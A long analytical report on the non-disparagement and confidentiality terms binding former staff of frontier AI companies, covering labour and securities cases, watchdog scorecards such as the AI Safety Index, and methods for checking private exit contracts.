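Meta used very similar wording in a mass layoff five years later. According to KTNV, it laid off 7,511 US employees between August 2022 and February 2023, and 7,236 of them (about 96%) signed a separation agreement in return for more severance pay. LCW's *Sections Of Separation Agreement Were Overly Broad Despite Savings Clause* (2024) reports that the agreement banned "disparaging, critical, or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta's products, its operations or the employee's departure. A separate clause barred employees from disclosing the agreement's terms to almost anyone except close family, financial advisers and the courts.

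These figures are the best public evidence of how widely any frontier AI company has used a ban on criticism. The layoff was company-wide, so some of the 7,236 may well have worked on AI. At OpenAI, outsiders have the wording but only a rough guess at how many people signed.

One former Meta employee filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) on 22 February 2023, a day after the board's *McLaren Macomb* ruling against a Michigan hospital. Meta argued that its agreement differed from the hospital's because a carve-out let employees contact the board and help with its investigations. Andrew Gollin, an administrative law judge at the NLRB, rejected that defence on 19 July 2024. He found that the carve-out did not cover all the rights that labour law protects, such as seeking support from other employees. It also appeared four or five pages away from the clauses it was supposed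 to restrict, and those clauses had no time limit. Gollin ordered Meta to stop using them and to post a notice saying that it would no longer enforce them.

Judge Gollin ruled Meta's clauses illegal. The Future of Life Institute attributes this ruling to the NLRB, but the board itself did not make it. Meta appealed to the board on 13 September 2024, and NLRB's *Meta Platforms, Inc* still listed the case as open in January 2026. A judge's order does not bind the employer while such an appeal is pending, so former staff cannot safely treat Gollin's decision as releasing them from the clauses.

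The precedent behind the decision could also be overturned. In April 2026 the board applied *McLaren Macomb* to another company's severance agreements, but two of the three members taking part said they would be open to reconsidering it, according to the NLRB (2026). By custom, the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent. Brightmine's *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions* (2026) reports that a third Republican member took office on 17 August. The board's general counsel has asked it to overrule *McLaren Macomb*, according to the law firm Benesch.

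Even if Gollin's decision survives, the limits of *McLaren Macomb* mean that someone who led a research team or wanted to warn the public about a model would probably need a different legal argument. Wynn-Williams cites the decision in her own suit and says that by 2017 her manager had taken away her power to hire, fire or discipline anyone. She needs to show this because US labour law would otherwise treat her as a supervisor.

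### The securities complaint about OpenAI

The whistleblowers who complained to the SEC about OpenAI in 2024 relied on the rule against impeding reports to the agency. In a letter to the SEC's chair that the Washington Post published that July, they alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards and to get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. They also alleged that the agreements' ban on criticism had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC. They asked the agency to make OpenAI hand over all its agreements and to fine it for each unlawful one.

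The leaked 2024 release supports only some of the whistleblowers' account, because it required consent for disclosures but also let employees give information to any government agency. The whistleblowers may have been describing earlier versions or other contracts. Employees who signed the release also gave up any money "from OpenAI" that resulted from an agency's investigation. The SEC pays whistleblower awards out of its own fund, so OpenAI could argue that the waiver did not cover them.

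Wynn-Williams makes a similar allegation about Meta. Section 4 of her severance agreement barred her from recovering "any monetary benefit" from a claim a government agency brought on her behalf. She argues that this unlawfully discourages reports to the SEC. Meta could reply that the SEC brings cases for the public, not for individual employees. The Foot Locker case shows that the SEC will punish a company for having a term that takes away awards, even if nobody has enforced it, but Foot Locker's wording was more explicit than Meta's.

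OpenAI responded in 2024 that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Outsiders could not check the claim about the whistleblower policy until OpenAI published the policy in October. OpenAI's statement about non-disparagement terms did not address the allegations about awards and consent.

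The SEC normally keeps its investigations confidential and can close one without explaining why, so a lack of public action would not mean it had found the agreements lawful. At Foot Locker's rate of about $1,000 per signatory, a fine covering 500 former employees would be $500,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI. A published order would be more useful to outsiders, because such orders usually quote the offending clause and often give the number of people who signed it.

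### xAI and trade secrets

xAI has gone to court over secrecy. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in federal court in San Francisco, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, accusing its rival of hiring xAI staff to obtain trade secrets.

Both suits are about taking information, and xAI could have brought them even if the people involved had never criticised the company. The suits therefore don't show whether xAI bans criticism by former staff. xAI would have no reason to quote a non-disparagement clause in a trade-secret complaint, so the absence of one from the filings would prove little.

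Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say that AI companies are increasingly suing competitors and former employees over trade secrets. Such suits could also deter safety researchers, because someone who copies internal test results to support a warning has done much of what these suits allege. US trade-secret law protects a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It offers no similar protection for giving the same material to a journalist.

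### Disputes that never become public

Outsiders know about the order against Wynn-Williams partly because Meta posted it on its website. Most companies would have no reason to do that, and arbitration hearings are normally closed. Other kinds of employment disputes also go to arbitration. In August 2026 a federal judge said that laid-off workers' claims that Meta used AI to target disabled staff probably belonged there (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

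A threat that keeps someone silent leaves even less evidence. Wynn-Williams says the clause kept her from speaking fully about Facebook for years after she signed it. If she had never written the book, there would have been no arbitration, no lawsuit and no public copy of section 9, and she would have looked like any other former executive with no complaints. Similarly, agreements signed by 7,236 people came before the labour board through a charge from just one former employee.

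## How watchdogs score the companies

Scorecards cover many companies at once, whereas a lawsuit exposes one company's contract, and only after a dispute. The best known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute publishes about twice a year. The nearest thing to a public score for exit terms is its row on what a company's reporting policy says about non-disparagement agreements. The institute works from published documents and companies' own answers, and nobody inspects signed contracts.

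### How the index gathers evidence and grades

The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July 2026. It covers Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The institute's staff collect company policies, technical reports, research papers and press coverage, and send each company a survey. The 2026 survey had 35 questions, 16 of them on whistleblowing. Staff sent it on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

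Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of the nine companies completed the survey: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, reporting no changes since the year before, so only the other three gave new answers.

Staff then sort the evidence into grading sheets for a panel of seven outside experts on AI and its governance. Each member gives every company a letter grade in up to six domains, depending on the member's expertise. The institute averages the grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades to get each company's overall grade. Members decide for themselves how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and their individual grades stay confidential.

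The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. The survey for the previous edition of its index, *AI Safety Index* (2025), also asked companies not to share confidential information, because the institute planned to publish their answers. Companies usually treat their exit agreements as confidential, so this request discouraged them from sending the agreements, which would have been the most useful evidence.

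### Three indicators on whistleblowing

The index has three whistleblowing indicators, all in its domain for governance and accountability.

**Policy transparency** measures how much of its reporting system a company has made public. Companies that publish nothing are in the lowest tier, and those that publish the full policy are in the highest. Within the top tier, the institute also looks for results, such as the number of reports and how many whistleblowers were satisfied. By June 2026 only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

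**Policy quality** is the only one of the three with numerical marks. The institute's staff mark 29 items from 0 to 10, using published documents and survey answers. They took most of the items from international standards and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and added some specific to AI. If they find no information on an item, the company gets 0 for it.

**Track record** covers how a company has behaved. The evidence includes known whistleblowing cases, leaks, resignations over safety, and the "use, scope, and enforcement" of NDAs and non-disparagement agreements. It is the only one of the three indicators under which a real exit agreement could count against a company.

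The institute sets a low standard for exit terms under this last indicator. In its notes on best practice, it asks for a public commitment not to enforce old NDAs on safety topics. Anthropic's 2024 promise about safety concerns roughly met that standard. The notes don't mention releases such as OpenAI's, which are worth much more to former staff.

The notes also recommend giving evidence from the past 24 months twice the weight of older evidence, to reward reform. Piper's reports on OpenAI's exit papers turned 24 months old in May 2026, days before the institute stopped collecting evidence.

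Most of the track-record evidence comes from the press, so it is richest for companies that have had leaks or lawsuits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) lists Sophie Zhang, a Facebook data scientist who turned down a severance agreement containing a non-disparagement clause and later testified to the British Parliament. Her case dates from 2020 and 2021, between Wynn-Williams's agreement and Meta's mass layoffs, which suggests that the company kept using such clauses.

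Some entries have lost important details as the institute shortened them. The July 2025 edition noted that Anthropic's 2024 statement was limited to safety concerns. By December, the entry cited Anthropic's "public renouncement" of the clauses but omitted that limit.

### The row on non-disparagement

One of the 29 policy-quality items is "NDA/Non-Disparagement Exceptions." For full marks, a company must explicitly state that these agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety.

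| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI | 10 | 0 | 0 |

These marks are a poor guide to how freely former staff can speak. A company could ban former staff from ever criticizing it in public and still score 10, as long as its policy exempted reports of safety concerns. A company that had never used such a ban, and so saw no need to mention one in its policy, could score 0.

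Meta and xAI both score 0, but on very different evidence. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause against a former employee, while there is no public evidence that xAI uses one. xAI left the survey question about such clauses blank in 2025 and did not return the 2026 survey, so its 0 may reflect only missing information. It scored 10 in July 2025, and nothing public suggests that it rewrote its contracts in the five months before its score fell to 0.

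OpenAI's score, which stayed at 7, is also hard to trace to its published policy. The institute cites the January 2026 policy as its source for OpenAI, but the main text of that policy doesn't mention non-disparagement clauses. The score may be based partly on the policy's general assurance that staff can go to outside authorities, or on OpenAI's survey answers.

### How little a zero costs Meta

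The non-disparagement row belongs to a group of seven items on protection from retaliation. Meta received these marks in July 2026:

| Item | Meta's mark |
|---|---|
| Keeping the whistleblower's identity confidential | 10 |
| Protecting responsible disclosure to the media | 0 |
| Listing and prohibiting forms of retaliation | 10 |
| Checking for retaliation for a year after an investigation | 0 |
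| Exceptions to NDAs and non-disparagement agreements | 0 |
| Protecting people who report in good faith | 10 |
| Protecting people who handle or support reports | 10 |

Meta's seven marks add up to 40, an average of about 5.7, which the index shows as 6. Full marks for non-disparagement would have raised the total to 50 and the average to about 7.1, shown as 7. Going from no exception to a perfect one would therefore raise the group's displayed score by one point.

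The non-disparagement row affects the overall policy score even less. That score is the average of five group averages, so the row makes up 1/35 of it. Raising Meta's mark from 0 to 10 would lift its overall score only from 4.7 to 5.0.

Meta's overall score was 2.2 in December 2025 and had more than doubled by July, probably in large part because Meta answered the survey this time. During those months, Meta was seeking penalties against Wynn-Williams for appearing at public events.

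According to the Future of Life Institute, the expert panel did take this enforcement into account, finding that Meta was "brought down by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement" and by other cases of suppressing dissent. The institute said Meta's policy scores were reasonable but its conduct undermined them, and recommended that the company align its culture with its policy.

Meta's governance grade still rose, from a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to a D+ in July 2026. It might have risen further without the Wynn-Williams case, but outsiders cannot tell how much the case affected the grade, because the panel's weights and individual grades are not public.

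The governance grades suggest that the panel looked well beyond policy documents. In July 2026 Google and Anthropic had almost the same policy score (5.6 and 5.7), yet Google received a C- for governance and Anthropic a B. This makes the governance grade a better guide to a company's conduct than the row on non-disparagement. But the grade also reflects corporate structure and disputes unrelated to exit terms, such as a Google sales employee's complaint about a manager's behaviour.

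### What companies answered about their clauses

Question 15 of the survey is the most direct public question anyone has put to these companies about exit terms. It asks whether any employment, separation or settlement agreement has a non-disparagement or confidentiality clause that could deter current or former employees from disclosing concerns about AI safety. Companies can choose one of four answers:

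- No, the company's agreements include no such restrictions.
- Yes, but the clauses limit only public disclosure, and explicitly leave people free to report internally or to regulators.
- Yes, but the company has a written policy never to enforce the clauses against disclosures about AI safety.
- Yes, and the company's standard clauses may restrict people from raising safety concerns.

| Company | Late 2025 | 2026 |
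|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No such restrictions | The same |
| OpenAI | Clauses limit only public disclosure | The same |
| Google DeepMind | Clauses limit only public disclosure | Skipped the section, reporting no changes |
| Meta | Did not return the survey | Left the question blank |
| xAI | Left the question blank | Did not return the survey |

OpenAI added an explanation, which the Future of Life Institute published in full. It said that its confidentiality clauses could affect some forms of public disclosure, and that its agreements have no non-disparagement clauses except where "an employee or former employee" has entered a mutual one. OpenAI repeated this in 2026, so it still made an exception for mutual agreements two years after announcing it. The wording suggests that some current employees may have such agreements too.

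Anthropic's "No", the best possible answer, is hard to take literally, because the question covers confidentiality clauses and in 2024 Anthropic referred to non-disclosure obligations in its existing agreements. Such a clause could easily deter a researcher from publishing an alarming test result. Anthropic may have considered only reports to managers and regulators, or only its current contract forms. OpenAI's "Yes" may therefore reflect a stricter reading of the question rather than harsher contracts.

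Part of the problem is that the question combines two kinds of clause, three kinds of contract, and both current and former staff. A company that bans criticism could therefore truthfully give the same answer as one that only protects trade secrets.

In another survey question, companies selected the groups that their whistleblowing policies protect from retaliation. In 2026 Anthropic and Meta selected all six groups on the list. OpenAI selected five, leaving out former employees, as it had in 2025. That fits the narrow definition of "you" in its published policy.

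The survey also asked which forms of retaliation the policies explicitly prohibit. Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 both listed legal action against the whistleblower, the form that former staff have most reason to fear. The ban would help someone who had reported a danger in a way the policy covers, but it might not help someone who had written a critical essay.

### When a published policy replaces a survey answer

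Another of the 29 items is whether a policy protects people who responsibly go to the media after internal and regulatory channels have failed, or when the public is in imminent danger. Anthropic's score on this item fell from 10 in December 2025 to 0 in July 2026.

The evidence on Anthropic changed between the December edition and the July marks. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy when the institute prepared the December edition, but had described its protections in the survey. It answered that it fully protected disclosure to outsiders, including journalists, when internal channels failed. Anthropic then published its policy on breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the institute used the March 2026 version for the July marks. Anthropic gave the same survey answer that year, but this time earned no points for it.

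The fall is therefore not good evidence that Anthropic withdrew a protection. Anthropic told the institute that it also has a broader internal whistleblowing policy, which could contain the protection it described. That policy is unpublished, so outsiders cannot check whether it does.

OpenAI also claimed full protection, but added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law, which would not cover disclosures to a journalist. The Future of Life Institute still gave OpenAI 10 for this item in December 2025, then lowered the score to 5 in July.

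Google kept its 10 on this item in both editions based on its own assurance, without ever publishing a full policy. Anthropic's score on the item fell after it let outsiders read its policy. But publishing the policy raised Anthropic's mark for accessibility from 0 to 10 and its overall policy score from 4.7 to 5.7.

Google's mark for non-disparagement exceptions rose from 7 to 9 between the same two editions, even though Google had reported no changes and the institute still cited the survey as its source. Its mark for protecting whistleblowers' identities rose from 2 to 8. The institute may have found other evidence or marked the old answers more generously. In either case, a two-point gap between companies means little.

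### Google's 9 and the London contract

The Washington Post reported on the lifetime ban in Google DeepMind's London contracts five months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, so the panel could not have considered the report.

Google's score of 9 doesn't necessarily conflict with the contract, because a reporting policy can protect warnings to a regulator while the contract still bans criticism in a newspaper.

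Google's answer to question 15 was also compatible with the ban, since it acknowledged clauses that limit public disclosure. The institute released that answer on 2 December 2025 in its press release for the edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The ban became widely known eleven months later. Few readers would have guessed from a multiple-choice answer that limits on "public disclosure" might cover a former employee's opinions for life.

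Google did not choose the survey answer for companies with a written policy of never enforcing their clauses against safety disclosures, though it later told the Post that it does not enforce the ban against former staff. Companies could choose only one answer, so Google's choice is only weak evidence that it had no such policy.

Google's score of 10 for protecting disclosure to the media is much harder to reconcile with the contract. A London researcher who had read the ban would have had good reason to think it forbade speaking to a journalist, even about a serious danger. UK law or Google's internal policies might override the ban in such a case, but the institute awarded full marks without seeing the contract or those policies.

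### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's table

AIWI, the non-profit that campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, has a simpler scorecard. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral on three levels of transparency:

| Level | What the company must make public | Companies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Basic facts, such as that a policy exists | All six |
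| 1 | The policy itself, including who it protects and how to report | OpenAI |
| 2 | Evidence of how well the system works, such as retaliation complaints and how many people left after reporting | None |

AIWI considers Level 0 insufficient and wants every company to reach at least Level 1.

AIWI's table has no date, which matters most for Anthropic. The institute counts Anthropic as having published a policy, but AIWI's table still shows it failing Level 1. The text around the table lists Anthropic among the companies that have published nothing, so that text probably dates from before Anthropic released its policy in December 2025. AIWI may not have updated the table since, or it may have decided that the policy, which it described as partial when it came out, is too narrow to count.

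AIWI warns that it rates only transparency, and that a company can score well with a poor policy or a history of retaliation. The criteria for its three levels do not mention NDAs or non-disparagement clauses, so OpenAI could have earned its "Yes" at Level 1 even if it had left its 2024 exit agreement unchanged.

AIWI supported the institute's research on the quality of whistleblowing policies, so the two scorecards are not fully independent. Agreement between them about a company's policy is weaker confirmation than agreement between two fully independent investigations.

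The Future of Life Institute lists several other projects that track AI companies. SaferAI, a non-profit, rates the companies' safety frameworks. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman runs two sites, one on how companies work to avert catastrophic risks and one on their safety claims. Stanford researchers have scored developers on how open they are about their models. None of these projects focuses on exit terms, according to the institute's descriptions. No public tracker appears to record which clauses each company uses, how many people have signed them, or how many people the company has released from them.

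## What former staff still may not say, and how far outsiders can check

In early December 2026, most people who had left OpenAI were free to criticise it, while people who had left Google DeepMind in London had only Google's assurance that it would not enforce a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Former staff of both companies, and very probably of the other three, still had to keep secret most of what they had learned there. The table gives the strongest public evidence for each company. "Unknown" means no evidence has surfaced, so the company may still use such a clause.

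| Company | Restriction on criticism | Restriction on confidential information | Who remains bound | Best evidence and its date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None in standard exit papers since May 2024; mutual bans remain | Yes, with an exemption for reports to regulators | Not to criticise: people with mutual agreements, number unknown. To confidentiality: former staff generally | Leaked contract and release letter, May 2024; company announcement, January 2026; survey answer, 2026 |
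| Anthropic | Bans in older severance agreements and some contracts outside the US, with a promise not to enforce them over safety concerns; current use on other subjects unknown | Very probably; wording unknown | Signatories with no individual release, number unknown | Cofounder's statement, July 2024; *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Lifetime ban in older London contracts, which Google says it does not enforce against former staff; US contracts unknown | Very probably; wording unknown | Past and present London staff on the older terms, number unknown | Contract seen by the Washington Post, and Google's reply, November 2026 |
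| Meta | Bans in a 2017 severance agreement and in layoff agreements of 2022–23; current terms unknown | Very probably; terms for AI researchers unknown | Sarah Wynn-Williams; up to 7,236 people from the layoffs, pending an appeal | Labour judge's decision, July 2024; arbitrator's order, March 2025 |
| xAI | Unknown | Very probably; wording unknown | Unknown | Trade-secret lawsuits, August and September 2025 |

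There is almost no public information about other developers' exit terms. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of NDA disputes or changes to NDAs at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

xAI's position has become harder to establish since SpaceX bought the company in February 2026. Employment contracts normally survive a sale like that, so people who left earlier presumably still owe the business whatever they promised xAI. People who leave now may sign SpaceX's forms instead. In late 2025 xAI told the Future of Life Institute that its internal whistleblowing policy explicitly covered only violations of law, and that it protected disclosure to outsiders only when they were a competent regulator. Such a policy offers nothing to someone who wants to warn the public about a lawful danger.

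### Restrictions that outlast the reforms

Confidentiality duties affect the most people, and breaking one can be expensive. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a passage from OpenAI's 2024 exit contract that made the employee liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach of the promises on confidentiality, criticism, competition and solicitation. Some of OpenAI's release emails lifted only the promises on criticism and solicitation, so on paper the recipients could still owe OpenAI an unlimited sum for revealing confidential information.

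Beth Barnes of METR, who signed one of these exit contracts, later took legal advice and came to think the whole contract was unlikely to be enforceable. No court is known to have ruled on it. A ruling against the exit contract would leave in place the separate confidentiality agreement that employees signed on their first day.

Mutual bans on criticism probably affect far fewer people, most of them senior. It is unclear what OpenAI asked of departing board members, who are not employees and might not have received the release letter. One former director, Holden Karnofsky, confirmed that he had not signed an exit agreement.

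Older contracts stay in force until someone amends them, which is why Google's London staff were still disputing theirs in November, as Radar Digital reported. Anthropic may have the same problem on a smaller scale. McCandlish announced a change to the company's standard agreements, but that would not by itself alter an employment contract that an employee outside the US signed in 2023. That employee might still be unable to criticise the company's business practices.

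Individually negotiated settlements are the hardest to trace, and changing a company's standard forms does not affect them. Outsiders don't know how many former AI researchers have signed one. Those who have probably include people who fell out with their employer seriously enough to threaten a legal claim, so they may have more to say than most.

The reforms could also be reversed. Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its clauses did not change the law that let it propose them, and that any other AI company could still propose similar ones.

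### A warning without its evidence

Bullock and Arnold's example of the model that can plan cyberattacks also shows how confidentiality affects public criticism. In their account, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think users could easily get around, then misrepresents the test results in public. Suppose a researcher who ran the tests has since resigned, and nothing in the researcher's contracts bans criticism.

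The researcher can publish an essay saying that the company is reckless and that its safety claims do not deserve trust. Readers will ask why. The reason is that the evaluators found a serious danger and the company's public account left it out, all of which the researcher learned at work. Even a vague sentence, such as "the published summary does not match the results", discloses something about the results.

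The company can reply that it tests its models thoroughly and that its former employee has offered no evidence. Outsiders have no way to tell who is right. Colleagues could confirm the story, but they owe the same duty of confidentiality. The researcher also risks a defamation suit by accusing the company of lying. Truth would be a defence, but most of the proof is in the company's files, and the researcher would need a court order to get them.

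The researcher could still go to the authorities, but if they did nothing, the public would be left with an essay and a denial.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

AI companies have good reasons to keep some things secret. The weights of a frontier model, the numbers it learned in training, cost a great deal to produce, and a competitor or a foreign government could copy them in one theft. Bullock and Arnold favour whistleblower protection but accept that an overly broad law might let disgruntled employees take technical secrets to a rival without penalty. Staff may also have seen users' private conversations, which neither the company nor a departing researcher has the right to publish.

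In safety research, a detailed account of how evaluators got round a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for doing it. A former employee who published one as a warning might make an attack more likely, and could not withdraw the account once it was public.

Critics answer that the contracts protect far more than this. OpenAI's 2024 exit contract treated the company's "philosophies" as confidential. The *Right to Warn* signatories accepted that people speaking publicly should protect trade secrets, at least while they had other ways to raise concerns. Barnes wanted clear protection for employees who report safety concerns, even if that requires disclosing confidential information.

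Regulators in other fields already receive company secrets from insiders. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since its programme began in 2012, and they expect insiders to be a key source of information on AI too. Reporting to an agency also guards against one person misjudging a danger, since officials can check the claim before anyone publishes it.

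The companies have a strong case for keeping weights, source code, users' data and the details of an attack secret. Their case is much weaker for the fact that a company skipped a test or misreported one, which would rarely help a thief or a competitor. Results from unreleased models are harder to judge, because the same result can help a rival learn how far the company has got and help the public learn how dangerous the model is. A contract could treat these categories differently.

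### Pressures that need no clause

A former employee who is legally free to speak may still own shares that they cannot sell. Barnes wrote that OpenAI offered only occasional chances to sell and did not let her donate her equity, put it in a donor-advised fund (an account for charitable giving) or give it to another employee. In September 2021, unable to sell, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. Her account shows how hard it was to give up a financial interest in the company. The claim that owning shares keeps people quiet is mostly conjecture. A shareholder would lose money if criticism lowered the company's valuation, but one person's essay will seldom do that.

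OpenAI's discretion over share sales is well documented, and so is its threat to exclude at least one departing employee from them. No public evidence shows that it ever excluded a critic from a sale. Even after OpenAI promised former staff equal treatment, anyone who doubted the promise would have had reason to stay on good terms with the company.

A stock-market listing removes much of this power, because shareholders can then sell to anyone. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported selling 830,000 of the company's shares on 27 November for about $75 million (Rao 2026, *SEC Form 4*). A serving executive could therefore sell on the market soon after the listing, but former staff may have had to wait, since companies commonly bar existing shareholders from selling for some months after they list. Anthropic had also considered an unusual arrangement for its employees, according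 to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Any claim that such a plan gave the company a hold over critics would be conjecture.

The evidence on careers is mostly testimony. Barnes listed informal powers that she thought discouraged criticism, including enforcing confidentiality rules more strictly against a critic and spreading false accounts of the critic's conduct among staff, but she gave no specific incidents. Selective enforcement would be especially hard to detect. If a confidentiality clause covers nearly everything, most people who talk about their old job will eventually breach it, and the company can choose which of them to pursue.

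Disputed dismissals may also make people cautious. The Future of Life Institute lists Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI executive dismissed in January 2026 after opposing a planned feature for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason for the dismissal. The institute also lists a DeepMind engineer who says Google dismissed him unfairly for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. There is documentation of both dismissals but not of the companies' motives.

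Some former staff hold back partly because of their new jobs. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out that people in AI policy or safety testing usually avoid attacking companies because they want to seem impartial. Several of these jobs also require them to give up their equity, so owning shares is a poor explanation for their silence.

### What Anthropic's listing papers include

US companies must attach important contracts when they register shares for sale, so a listing might reveal a frontier AI company's standard employment papers. Anthropic filed its papers on 26 October 2026, and the inventory of exhibits in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, mentions no standard employment contract, staff confidentiality agreement or standard separation agreement. Rijo counted 33 exhibits, including 14 that the company filed as material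 contracts. Those 14 cover equity plans and severance, along with matters such as office leases, a credit agreement and a chip lease.

This is normal for a listing. The SEC's rules are for investors, so they focus on contracts that matter to the whole business and on the pay of directors and senior executives. They usually don't cover a researcher's employment contract.

The severance and equity exhibits are still worth checking for restrictions on speech. Severance usually requires a release of claims, and if the company attaches that release, anyone can see whether it bans criticism. But if the plan only requires a release that the company finds acceptable, as OpenAI's 2023 equity agreement did, the company can add the ban later. The inventory lists only titles, so it doesn't show which approach Anthropic took, and the severance terms may apply only to executives.

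One condition on departing staff has become public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the cofounders, which carries votes on a few matters and has no economic value. Rijo reports that holders lose it if they go to work for a competitor. This gives Anthropic little leverage over critics, because losing the stock costs them no money and depends on where they go to work, not on what they say.

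Securities filings will probably reveal few bans on criticism. Google and Meta had both been public companies for years before journalism and litigation revealed their clauses.

### Six ways to check a private contract

This table lists the methods from most to least informative about what binds a company's former staff as a group.

| Rank | Method | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An auditor's review of all agreements | Papers the company withholds; spoken threats |
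| 2 | A duty to disclose under penalty | Clauses outside the rule's definitions; false reports that nobody investigates |
| 3 | A published standard form | Older versions, negotiated changes and the number of people who signed |
| 4 | A signed release shown by its holder | Everyone else's contracts; other agreements the holder signed |
| 5 | A standing public statement by a former employee | Clauses the person has forgotten or misread; everyone else's contracts |
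| 6 | A company's assurance | Whatever the company leaves out; a later change of mind |

An auditor could use payroll records to list everyone who has left, then ask the company for each person's agreements. Checking a sample with the former employees would help catch missing documents. The auditor could then publish the wording of each clause and the number of people it binds without naming anyone or revealing technical secrets. No frontier AI company is known to have commissioned such a review.

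The auditor would also need the right to publish unwelcome findings. For comparison, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an NDA covers outside safety testers' results from tests before a model's release, and that some testers may publish them after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text. METR published on those terms and noted that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. If a company could redact an auditor's report on exit terms, readers would need a similar note from the auditor.

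A legal duty to disclose would reach companies that would never volunteer for an audit. It ranks second because companies tend to disclose only what a rule names, as Anthropic's exhibits illustrate. A useful rule would require companies to disclose the text of every clause that restricts criticism, the number of people still bound and the number released, and it would cover settlements and foreign subsidiaries. The penalty would have to be large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Combining the duty with an audit would be better than either alone, because the threat of a penalty would give the company a reason to hand over everything.

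Published exit papers give the exact wording of the terms, so they are more useful than a summary or a survey answer. None of the five companies appears to publish its standard exit papers. Doing so would take little effort, reveal no technology, and let job candidates read the terms before accepting an offer.

The best evidence of what a particular person may say is their signed release, if it covers the right documents. OpenAI's email to Barnes offered her less protection under her other documents than under her exit agreement, so someone who showed only the part of such an email about the exit agreement would seem freer to speak than they were.

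A former employee's public statement is easier to obtain and can cover every agreement at once, but readers have to trust the person's memory and reading of the contract. The statement can also go out of date if the person later signs a settlement. One participant in the online discussion of OpenAI's agreements suggested that companies using canaries could date them and publish them regularly. A former employee could likewise publish a dated statement each year. If the statements stopped, readers would have reason to ask why, though the person might just have lost interest.

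A company's assurance ranks last as evidence because the company chooses what to mention, as Google did in its 2025 survey answer, even though it knows its own contracts best. An assurance still has some value, since a false one would embarrass the company.

Companies could make their assurances more credible by letting employees contradict them. Barnes supported an idea from the researcher Paul Christiano that a company mark certain public statements and let employees anonymously attach caveats or contradictions that everyone can see. She thought it would suit promises to halt development at a dangerous level of capability. It would also suit claims about exit terms, provided former staff could respond too.
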